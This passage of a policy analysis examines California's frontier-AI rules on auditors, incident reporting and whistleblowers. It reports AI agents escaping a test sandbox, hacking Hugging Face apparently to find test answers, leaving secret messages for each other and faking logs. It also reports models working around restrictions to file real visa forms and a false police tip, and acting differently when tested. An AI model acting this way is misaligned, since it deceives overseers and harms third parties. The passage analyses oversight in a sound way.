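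Supporters of state standards can answer the objection in three ways. One is to set standards for outcomes. The state might require that a model give an untrained person no substantial help towards a biological weapon, and let the developer choose the safeguards. Such a rule would still apply as technology changed, and a developer could adopt a better safeguard without asking permission. But someone would still have to test whether the model meets the rule, and the tests are unreliable. An outcome-based standard therefore helps most if the developer has to prove that it complies, because weak evidence then counts against release.

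The state could also revise its standards as knowledge improves. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI calls for institutions that can take in new evidence and "update standards over time", so a leading developer accepts the idea, at least for a federal system. A state agency could make regular revisions through rulemaking, but it would still need people who understand the newest models, and AI companies can pay them far more than a state can.

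The state could also borrow from existing standards. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and the International Organization for Standardization has a standard for how organisations manage AI, ISO/IEC 42001. Lost Coast Outpost reported that Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, has called for countries and AI companies to form standards committees. Borrowing existing standards would save time and spare developers from conflicting rules. However, these standards mostly describe good management, such as assigning responsibility and keeping records, and a company can do all of that and still release a dangerous model.

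The objection therefore affects what the first standards should contain more than whether California should have any. Security, record-keeping and the timing of tests are ready for binding rules. Numerical limits on a model's capabilities would be premature for most risks.

### The European code of practice

The closest existing model is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS concluded that the EU system covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

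Under the safety and security chapter of the EU's code, a developer still writes its own framework, but it has to define in advance which risks it considers acceptable and may not release a model whose risks go beyond them. It also gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework and publishes a summary if needed. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, which is 300 times the most that California can collect for one violation of SB 53.

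California could copy much of the code into its own minimum standards, and the three developers that signed it would have little basis for calling those parts unworkable. But the code leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, subject to the Commission's scrutiny. A California agency that made this decision itself would go further than Europe has, on the question where the evidence is weakest.

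## Independent auditors inside AI companies

GovOps wants independent auditors to check whether developers meet the state's standards. Two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 prepare for this. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state recognise independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

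### SB 813: who counts as an IVO

Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an IVO is an AI auditor that GovOps has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the methods for doing so. An applicant has to show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks and other methods it plans to use. GovOps writes the criteria, and it must at least consider whether an applicant:

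- can assess the risks of an AI system in operation
- has staff with enough technical expertise
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- is free from the control of the company it assesses

GovOps must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider false statements in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because an IVO may hold details of a developer's models that thieves would want.

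An early version of the bill gave developers of certified models a defense against lawsuits over harm the models caused. Lawmakers weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then removed that too. A court may now treat an audit as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive. The changes removed the main incentive for developers to hire an IVO voluntarily, but they also mean that a certificate from a lenient auditor can no longer shield a company from liability to people its model has harmed.

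A June 2026 version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards for AI systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Technology trade associations opposed the bill at that stage. The final law has no commission and gives GovOps the smaller job of setting criteria for the auditors. GovOps's November proposal for baseline standards would therefore revive an idea that lawmakers had considered and dropped a few months earlier.

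### AB 1405: how auditors must behave

AB 1405 applies to a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with California law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct one without registering with GovOps. Each registered auditor must describe its procedures and the standards it applies, and GovOps publishes this online. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the same website, and GovOps can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to respond or fix the problem.

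The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also sets out what an audit report must contain:

- the scope of the audit, its results and the evidence for them
- measures that would fix each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the company has followed its own internal safety rules
- the audit's limitations, including any gaps in the auditor's access

The rule on limitations is useful because a company that keeps auditors away from a system can expect them to report it. But the auditor only has to give the report to the company. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, so the state might not learn of a serious flaw that an auditor documents. Under SB 813, IVOs must send GovOps and the Legislature a yearly report, but it covers their methods, governance and funding, not their findings about particular developers.

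Under AB 1405's independence rules, an auditor cannot have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment, although ordinary payment for the audit doesn't count. It also cannot review its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit is weak. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from doing so for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

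### The deadlines, and what stays voluntary

GovOps originally had until 1 January 2028 to carry out its main duties under SB 813 and until 1 January 2029 to open the registry. The September executive order from the Governor of California shortened both periods:

| Task | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish IVO application requirements, procedures and criteria | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
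| Open the auditor registry, set fees and start taking misconduct reports | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | No change |

A governor can tell an agency to work faster but cannot change the date a statutory ban starts, so the registry will probably be open for 13 months while unregistered auditors can still sell the same audits. GovOps has to publish the criteria by the May deadline, but it will still need time to receive and assess applications before California has any IVOs.

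SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to engage an IVO to develop or operate an AI system. SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly. Illinois has since gone further, passing a law in 2026 that a California State Senate press release describes as the first in the country to require third-party safety auditors.

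### What GovOps would change

GovOps would make independent verification mandatory and continuous for large frontier developers, according to the press release from the Governor of California.

| | Under the 2026 laws | Under GovOps's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Does a developer need an auditor? | No | Yes |
| When does the auditor work? | When the developer asks | From training through deployment |
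| Where? | Wherever the two sides agree | On site at the developer |
| What can the auditor see? | Whatever the developer allows | The people and information it needs for the audit |
| What is the auditor's status? | A designation that GovOps can withdraw | A licence that the state can revoke |
| Who selects the auditor? | The developer | The Legislature would decide; assignment by the state is one option |
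| Who pays? | Usually the developer | The Legislature would decide |

Lost Coast Outpost reported that the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or technical expertise. SB 813 already allows something similar, but an organisation that loses its designation under that law loses only a mark of quality, and developers may keep hiring it for risk assessments. If the law required developers to use licensed auditors, an auditor that lost its licence would also lose that part of its business.

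The case for on-site auditors rests on attacks that models carried out during testing in 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, later wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", as quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring that outsiders would have struggled to find without deep access.

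Auditors who spend years working alongside the people they assess may also start to see things as the company does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission permanently stations inspectors at nuclear power plants but, partly to prevent this, limits how long each can stay at one site. California could set similar limits. Rotating auditors would take more work in AI than in nuclear power, because each new team would have to learn the developer's software, which changes every few months.

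### One audit, step by step

Suppose lawmakers adopt GovOps's recommendations and a large frontier developer is about to train a new model. The developer and test results below are invented, and the sequence is one plausible way to carry out the recommendations.

1. An auditing organisation applies to GovOps for a licence. It names its experts, discloses where its money comes from and describes its tests. GovOps checks the application against its criteria and grants the licence.
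2. The state assigns the organisation to the developer. If lawmakers decide against assignment, the developer picks one from the list of licence holders.
3. A team of auditors moves into the developer's offices. The team can question engineers, read the unredacted safety framework, use the unreleased model and examine the records of what the company's AI agents have done.
4. While training continues, the auditors test early versions of the model and compare the developer's practices with the state's baseline standards. They also check that the developer can shut the model down, and that its figures on automated research are accurate.
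5. The auditors find that the model gives useful help with a dangerous biological procedure in 9 of 50 attempts. The developer's own staff had recorded none, because they had asked only in English. The auditors write this up along with the parts of the system they had no time to examine.
6. They send the findings to the developer and the state. If the developer does not fix the problem, officials can issue a corrective-action order, which the company can contest in court before it takes effect. An emergency shutdown order would be available only for something much more urgent.
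7. The developer adds a safeguard and the auditors repeat the test. They stay on for the next model, and GovOps can look into the quality of their work at any time.

The auditors gather evidence but never give the developer orders. State officials decide how to respond. This division is sensible because a private organisation is unelected and would face enormous pressure if it could halt a model worth billions of dollars.

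Steps 2 and 6 need the most work from lawmakers. The Legislature would have to decide who selects and pays the auditors and how quickly auditors must report a danger. It would also have to require that findings be sent to the state, which the 2026 laws do not do. Finally, it would have to decide whether training may continue while the auditors and the developer dispute a result, since allowing it would give the developer a reason to prolong the dispute.

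Lawmakers will also have to choose what auditors check first, because no team could check everything. In a statement published by California's governor, AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, agreed with GovOps that IVOs should prioritize monitoring steps toward recursive self-improvement. Auditors would then start with the research teams before moving to the product teams.

Anthropic has published its own terms for independent evaluation, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces in its analysis. Evaluators would see the unredacted version of the developer's latest risk report, have access to its most capable models and receive reasonable answers to relevant questions. They would have to protect confidential information, and they would publish a review of the risk report in which they could disagree with the developer's conclusions and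 object to its redactions.

These terms give evaluators less access than an on-site team would have, since they could not talk to engineers in person or watch a training run day to day. But their publication terms are better than anything in AB 1405, because a developer cannot quietly shelve a critical review that is already public. Lawmakers could combine the access that GovOps proposes with the published reviews that Anthropic suggests, and Anthropic, at least, would have little reason to object to publication.

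### When a company hires its own auditor

Under the 2026 laws, a company normally hires and pays the auditor that assesses it. SB 813 allows an IVO to accept payment from that company at reasonable market rates if neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results. This prevents a developer from paying a bonus for a good report, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year.

Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories will want to keep working with them. Even without any threat, an evaluator who is unsure whether to call a result "alarming" or "worrying" knows that the laboratory would prefer the milder word.

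Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, similarly told Axios that because companies give access to their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Bauer-Kahan said evaluators were telling her they had to be careful if they wanted companies to let them back in, according to Lost Coast Outpost. She asked what they were avoiding saying as a result. None of these statements proves that an evaluator has softened a particular finding, but three people with different roles describe the same incentive, and two of them have worked at an organisation that companies depend on for credible evaluations.

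The small number of customers makes the pressure worse. Suppose an IVO audits four developers and each pays it $15 million a year. If one of them leaves because of a harsh report, the IVO loses a quarter of its income and may have to lay off a quarter of its staff. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can survive the loss of almost any of them.

An auditor can depend on a developer without taking a fee from it. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it used about $400,000 worth of API credits, which pay for access to a model over the internet. OpenAI provided the credits free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This doesn't mean that the investigation was biased, but OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied both the model and the credits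 to run it, and could have refused.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had a similar arrangement for pollution. Certain industrial plants had to send the state yearly reports from certified environmental auditors, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

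The experiment covered 473 plants and ran for two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the others to hire their auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent teams measured some of the pollution again to check the auditors' readings.
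- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors hired by the plants they inspected reported that only 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the law.

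Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully at plants they were assigned to than at plants that hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction relative to how much plants usually differ. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters.

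This is much stronger evidence than the testimony from AI evaluators, because the researchers compared randomly chosen groups and checked the auditors' reports against independent measurements. It also suggests that certification is not enough, since Gujarat's auditors had official approval and still reported what their customers wanted. If California licensed its auditors but let developers choose and pay them, it would keep the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

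However, the researchers introduced several changes together, so nobody can tell from the main results how much random assignment would have achieved by itself. If California copied the random assignment but not the repeat measurements, it might leave out the more effective change.

Measurements are also harder to repeat with AI. Two competent teams that sample the same chimney on the same day should get similar readings, but two teams that test a frontier model for dangerous knowledge may not, because one team is better at asking questions and some models now behave differently when they detect a test. A second IVO could still rerun a sample of the first one's tests with the same prompts and settings. That would expose invented or carelessly recorded results, but not a test that was too easy.

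### How the state could assign auditors

Assigning auditors purely by lottery would work poorly in California. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many audit firms that could do much the same work, while California has a handful of large frontier developers and may have only a few IVOs. One IVO may specialise in biological weapons and another in cybersecurity, so a random draw could pick the wrong one. GovOps suggests that lawmakers consider having state officials assign evaluations, which would let them match an auditor's skills to the job.

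If the state assigns auditors, officials could favor one with political connections or send a hostile one to a company that had annoyed the governor. Published criteria would help, as would letting developers object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, such as one that had recently advised a competitor. As a compromise, GovOps could name three suitable IVOs and pick one at random.

Payment is easier to fix. Developers could pay into a state fund, which would pay the auditors at a fixed rate for a fixed term, whatever they found. Developers would still bear the cost but couldn't end the contract or negotiate the fee. SB 813 permits but doesn't require an IVO to take money from the company it assesses, so this would not contradict the existing law. The rate would have to be high enough for a thorough audit, because an auditor on a low fixed fee can increase its profit by doing less.

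If the state can take over only one task, choosing auditors matters more than paying them. An auditor has little to gain from being lenient if the developer pays it but cannot replace it. If the state handles the payments but the developer still chooses the auditor each year, the soft pressure that Saurous described will continue.

### Whether there are enough auditors

Evaluators were already struggling in the summer of 2026, when most of their work was voluntary. Some told Axios that companies now gave them days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Several testers often had to share one connection to the model with usage limits, so they could not run large tests in the time available.

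The tests are getting more expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which a model would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws in software. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. A test with 20 of these flaws could cost $2 million to build, and it would lose much of its value once the flaws became public.

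The most serious shortage is of people. If ten developers each needed an on-site team of eight, California would need 80 specialists, plus replacements for those who left. Most people with the right experience work at the developers. AB 1405's 12-month rule is right, but it will reduce this small pool further by keeping some recent employees off audits of their former teams.

Registration could add to the cost. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports that GovOps expected the bill to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, although that estimate was for an earlier version. The law lets the agency charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of running the system. If 20 auditors split $5 million a year equally, each would pay $250,000 a year, which a small nonprofit could not afford. The state would probably have to pay part of the cost.

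Industry critics of audit requirements have a point. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, noted that the auditing industry was still developing and that audits were costly, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. If the state required audits before there were enough auditors, it could license weak ones to meet demand. A poor audit may be worse than none if it makes officials and the public less vigilant.

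But some of the shortage comes from the voluntary system. Chan described the short testing periods, limited access and expensive tests as "downstream" of companies choosing whether to let evaluators in. A legal right of access would give the same evaluators more time and better tools, so each could do more. A guaranteed market would also attract investors and staff. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 in favor of standards for independent evaluators, which shows interest in the work but not whether the signers are available or qualified to do it.

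Accountants and security firms can do the parts of an audit that don't require rare specialists. They already check who has access to a system, whether a company keeps complete records and whether it follows its own procedures. AB 1405 makes it easy for licensed accountants to take part, because they can satisfy many of its rules by following those of their profession. The specialists could then concentrate on dangerous capabilities and on whether a model is deceiving its testers. SB 813 also directs GovOps to accept, where practicable, audits that companies have done for similar requirements elsewhere, so one team's audit might satisfy both California and Illinois.

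California could therefore begin with the most advanced developers and the checks that ordinary auditors can do, then add other developers and checks as IVOs hire and train people. Waiting until there are plenty of auditors would be a mistake, because few people will train for a job that no company has to fill.

### The surcharge for CalCompute

The surcharge that GovOps recommends on audit fees would go to CalCompute, a large cluster of AI chips that researchers and others could use instead of buying their own or renting from a technology company. SB 53 created a group within GovOps to design the cluster. The design is due by 1 January 2027 and must include the cost of building and maintaining the cluster and recommendations on how to fund it, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. Becerra supported funding CalCompute during his campaign for governor.

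The surcharge could help with CalCompute's running costs, but it would probably raise too little to build the cluster. If ten developers each paid $15 million a year for audits, a 10% surcharge would bring in $15 million a year. New York's similar project, Empire AI, started with about $400 million in public and private money, which would take California more than 26 years to collect at that rate.

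One purpose of CalCompute, the public computing cluster, is to support safety testing. IVOs could use it to develop tests, practise on open-weight models and analyse their results, and they would need fewer free credits from the companies they audit. They would still not be fully independent, because they would have to run unreleased models on the developers' own machines. Developers will not want to copy those models' weights to an outside cluster, where they would be easier to steal.

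The surcharge has the drawback of making auditing more expensive. A developer that negotiates its own audit fee would save on both the fee and the surcharge by choosing a smaller audit. This matters less if the state sets the fee. A levy on a developer's revenue or research spending would raise money from the same companies without giving them a reason to want less auditing.

Either version may be difficult to pass. Under Proposition 26, which voters approved in 2010, most state charges count as taxes unless they pay for a specific benefit, service or regulatory task. A charge on audits that funds a public computing cluster looks more like a tax than a regulatory fee. If it is a tax, it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of the Legislature, while the audit requirement could normally pass with a simple majority.

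## Reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers

Auditors would not see everything a developer's models do, so the state also needs to hear from the developer when something goes wrong, and from its workers if the developer stays silent. SB 53 has rules for both, but its reporting rule did not apply when OpenAI's models attacked another company in the summer of 2026.

### What SB 53 makes reportable

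Every frontier developer, large or small, must tell Cal OES about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
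- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only item on the list that a developer must report even if no one has been harmed. The requirement excludes deception that occurs during a test designed to provoke it.

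When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has a shorter deadline of 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police or another public safety agency.

An incident report can be short. Cal OES's form has to cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer can amend the report later. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES only has to review developers' reports. Cal OES may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. SB 53 does not require developers to tell the public about incidents.

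### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The models were supposed to work in an isolated environment, but agents running on them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report and the two companies' public statements give these dates:

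- **8 July:** Agents reach the public internet.
- **11 to 13 July:** They break into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible.
- **19 July:** OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI concludes that its models were probably responsible, informs Hugging Face and begins containment.
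- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses its role publicly.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face counted some 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on the attack. The agents obtained credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private collections of code, and accessed five customer datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. OpenAI said its own customers' data and services were unaffected.

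Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The police therefore spent five days dealing with a crime by an unknown attacker. For the first three of those days, OpenAI had not noticed that its own models were involved.

Cal OES decided that SB 53 did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told lawmakers on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

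### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet by accident and gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. Meta also disclosed incidents, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken actions on real websites that nobody had asked for, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one case in which Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website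 and submitted that. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

In July, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so it probably wasted little time. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anthropic described the overall impact of these actions as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

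The public knows about most of these cases because the companies chose to publish them. Fischer and Presta note in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies currently decide what to report, when and how. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

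### What GovOps would change

GovOps recommends changes to both the deadlines and the definition:

| | SB 53 now | GovOps's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Urgent deadline | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable without an injury |
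| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Attempts reportable, even if nobody is hurt |

The change on model weights is the easiest to justify. A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards and use it in secret, so an injury might follow months later or be impossible to trace to the theft. A report made only after an injury would be of little use to anyone trying to recover the weights or prepare for an attack.

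Lawmakers will need to define an attempt to steal model weights. Large technology companies constantly receive fraudulent emails and automated probes, and some of the senders would no doubt like to obtain a frontier model. A sensible rule might cover attackers who reach a system that stores weights or obtain credentials for one.

Loss of control is harder to define. The executive order defines it by whether a system exceeds its developer's limits, which covers both the spam tip in Philadelphia and the attack on Hugging Face. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in June that no agreed method existed for evaluating loss of control. It compared the problem to the difficulty with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the government still had not settled on a definition of an incident serious enough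 to report.

The vetoed SB 1047 offered one possible definition of an incident. As given in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, it included a model acting on its own initiative and a critical failure of the controls on a model, but only if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Philadelphia tip almost certainly would not have qualified, though Senator Wiener believes the Hugging Face attack would have.

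### The Hugging Face attack under both sets of rules

The attack clearly doesn't fit three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the current rules. It caused no deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the agents' deception had to be reported under SB 53. METR investigated and found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception only during tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore read the exclusion too broadly when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But to be reportable, the deception would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk,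 and officials could reasonably doubt that it did.

Even if the attack had qualified, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to report it, 15 days after it linked its models to Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly two weeks before that deadline.

Under GovOps's proposals, the attack would be reportable as a loss of control. Counting from 20 July, the 48-hour deadline would have fallen on 22 July, a day after OpenAI's public announcement, so the shorter deadline would not have changed when the state learned of the attack.

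The proposals could have helped earlier, because OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The table is based on two assumptions: that a loss of control counts even if the damage stays inside the company, and that the 48 hours begin when staff first observe the loss of control.

| What OpenAI's staff observed | Date | Required report under SB 53 | Deadline under GovOps's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
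| An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | About 26 May | None | About 28 May |
| Agents in a cybersecurity test probing the research network | 27 June | None | 29 June |
| Agents with administrator-level control of an internal system | 5 July | None | 7 July |
| A probable link between OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face attack | 20 July | None | 22 July |

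The discovery on 5 July is the most important. OpenAI took the affected system offline, added protections and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. With both the new definition and the shorter deadline, a report would have been due on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. With the new definition but the old 15-day deadline, it would not have been due until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The two changes therefore work much better together than separately.

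A report on 7 July might not have prevented the attack. Cal OES would have had to understand it, and under current law the office could not have ordered OpenAI to stop testing. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand at the time how significant the messages between agents were. Lawmakers should therefore specify whether a company "discovers" an incident when an engineer sees it or when a manager understands it. If only the manager's knowledge counted, a company could delay its reports by being slow to pass warnings to managers.

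A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can't help when a developer isn't monitoring for incidents. In the Philadelphia case, the 48 hours would have begun only once Anthropic noticed the tip. Monitoring standards and on-site auditors would do more to shorten the delay before discovery.

### Early reports and too many reports

An early report can help people outside the company. Hugging Face spent several days investigating an attack without knowing its source, and OpenAI later found that the agents had also used the credentials of other organisations' users. Disclosure also leads other developers to check their own records, as Anthropic did in July. In Forlini (2026), *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Helen Toner of CSET called for a fuller account so that people could learn from the case "rather than blowing past it". Reports sent only to Cal OES would not meet that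 demand unless the office shared the lessons.

The main drawback is the number of reports. OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control would have produced at least 80 reports from a single developer, some of them probably about trivial events. If Cal OES staff spent two days on each, they would need 160 working days, most of a year for one person. They could easily miss a serious warning among the rest. Singer and colleagues list the sorting of incident information among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

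The first reports will also contain mistakes. Early press coverage reported that three OpenAI models were involved in the attack, while OpenAI's later investigation found two. The attorney general's complaint and OpenAI's report still differ on which company alerted the other. A developer that risks a penalty for getting these details wrong will have its lawyers check every line, which takes up time its engineers need to contain the incident.

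This is a reason to require less in the first report rather than allow 15 days for it. A developer can say within 48 hours that its agents have left a test environment and may have reached another company, even if it doesn't yet know how. SB 53's short form and provision for amendments already suit this approach. Lawmakers could add a deadline for a full report a few weeks later and protect developers who make honest mistakes in the first one. Minor incidents, such as the Philadelphia tip, could go into a monthly summary.

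Other governments already set shorter deadlines than California. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers 72 hours, according to CSIS, while the EU's code of practice varies the deadline with the severity of the incident. If New York's deadline had applied to OpenAI's discovery on 5 July, the report would have been due on 8 July, the day the agents got out. The difference between 48 and 72 hours will rarely matter as much as it would have in that case, and either is a large improvement on 15 days. California and New York could agree on a single deadline and form so that developers don't have to write two versions of the same report during an emergency. SB 53 also lets Cal OES accept reports made under a federal system if that system's requirements are at least substantially equivalent.

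Developers' reports will miss some dangers, however short the deadline. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. The developer of an open model may never learn that someone has used it this way. Matias and Zhang argue for independent incident reporting, and California could start by requiring Cal OES to review the reports it gets from the public.

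### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and sent OpenAI a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November, two days before GovOps published its recommendations, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main claims against OpenAI. The first is that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own policies. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an activity that interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that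 OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that the company withheld details of its other incidents from investigators.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. The suit also seeks the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control once, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. If it counted each misled customer instead, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion.

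OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published, the safeguards it had strengthened and its willingness to work with Bonta's office on industry standards.

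The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's point that the problem is widespread. But they don't refute the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards, and OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The nuisance claim may be harder to prove because the attack mainly affected one company and ended in July. Bonta will have to show that OpenAI's testing still endangers a much larger group.

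A lawsuit is also a slow way for the state to get information. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission, but they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Bonta's office learned of the 80 incidents only after it began a formal investigation. GovOps's proposals would have required OpenAI to report each incident that met the new definition as it happened.

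### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

When a developer doesn't report a danger, the state may depend on an employee to do so. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting, or use a contract to stop them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The protection applies only to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over the employee or the power to deal with the problem.

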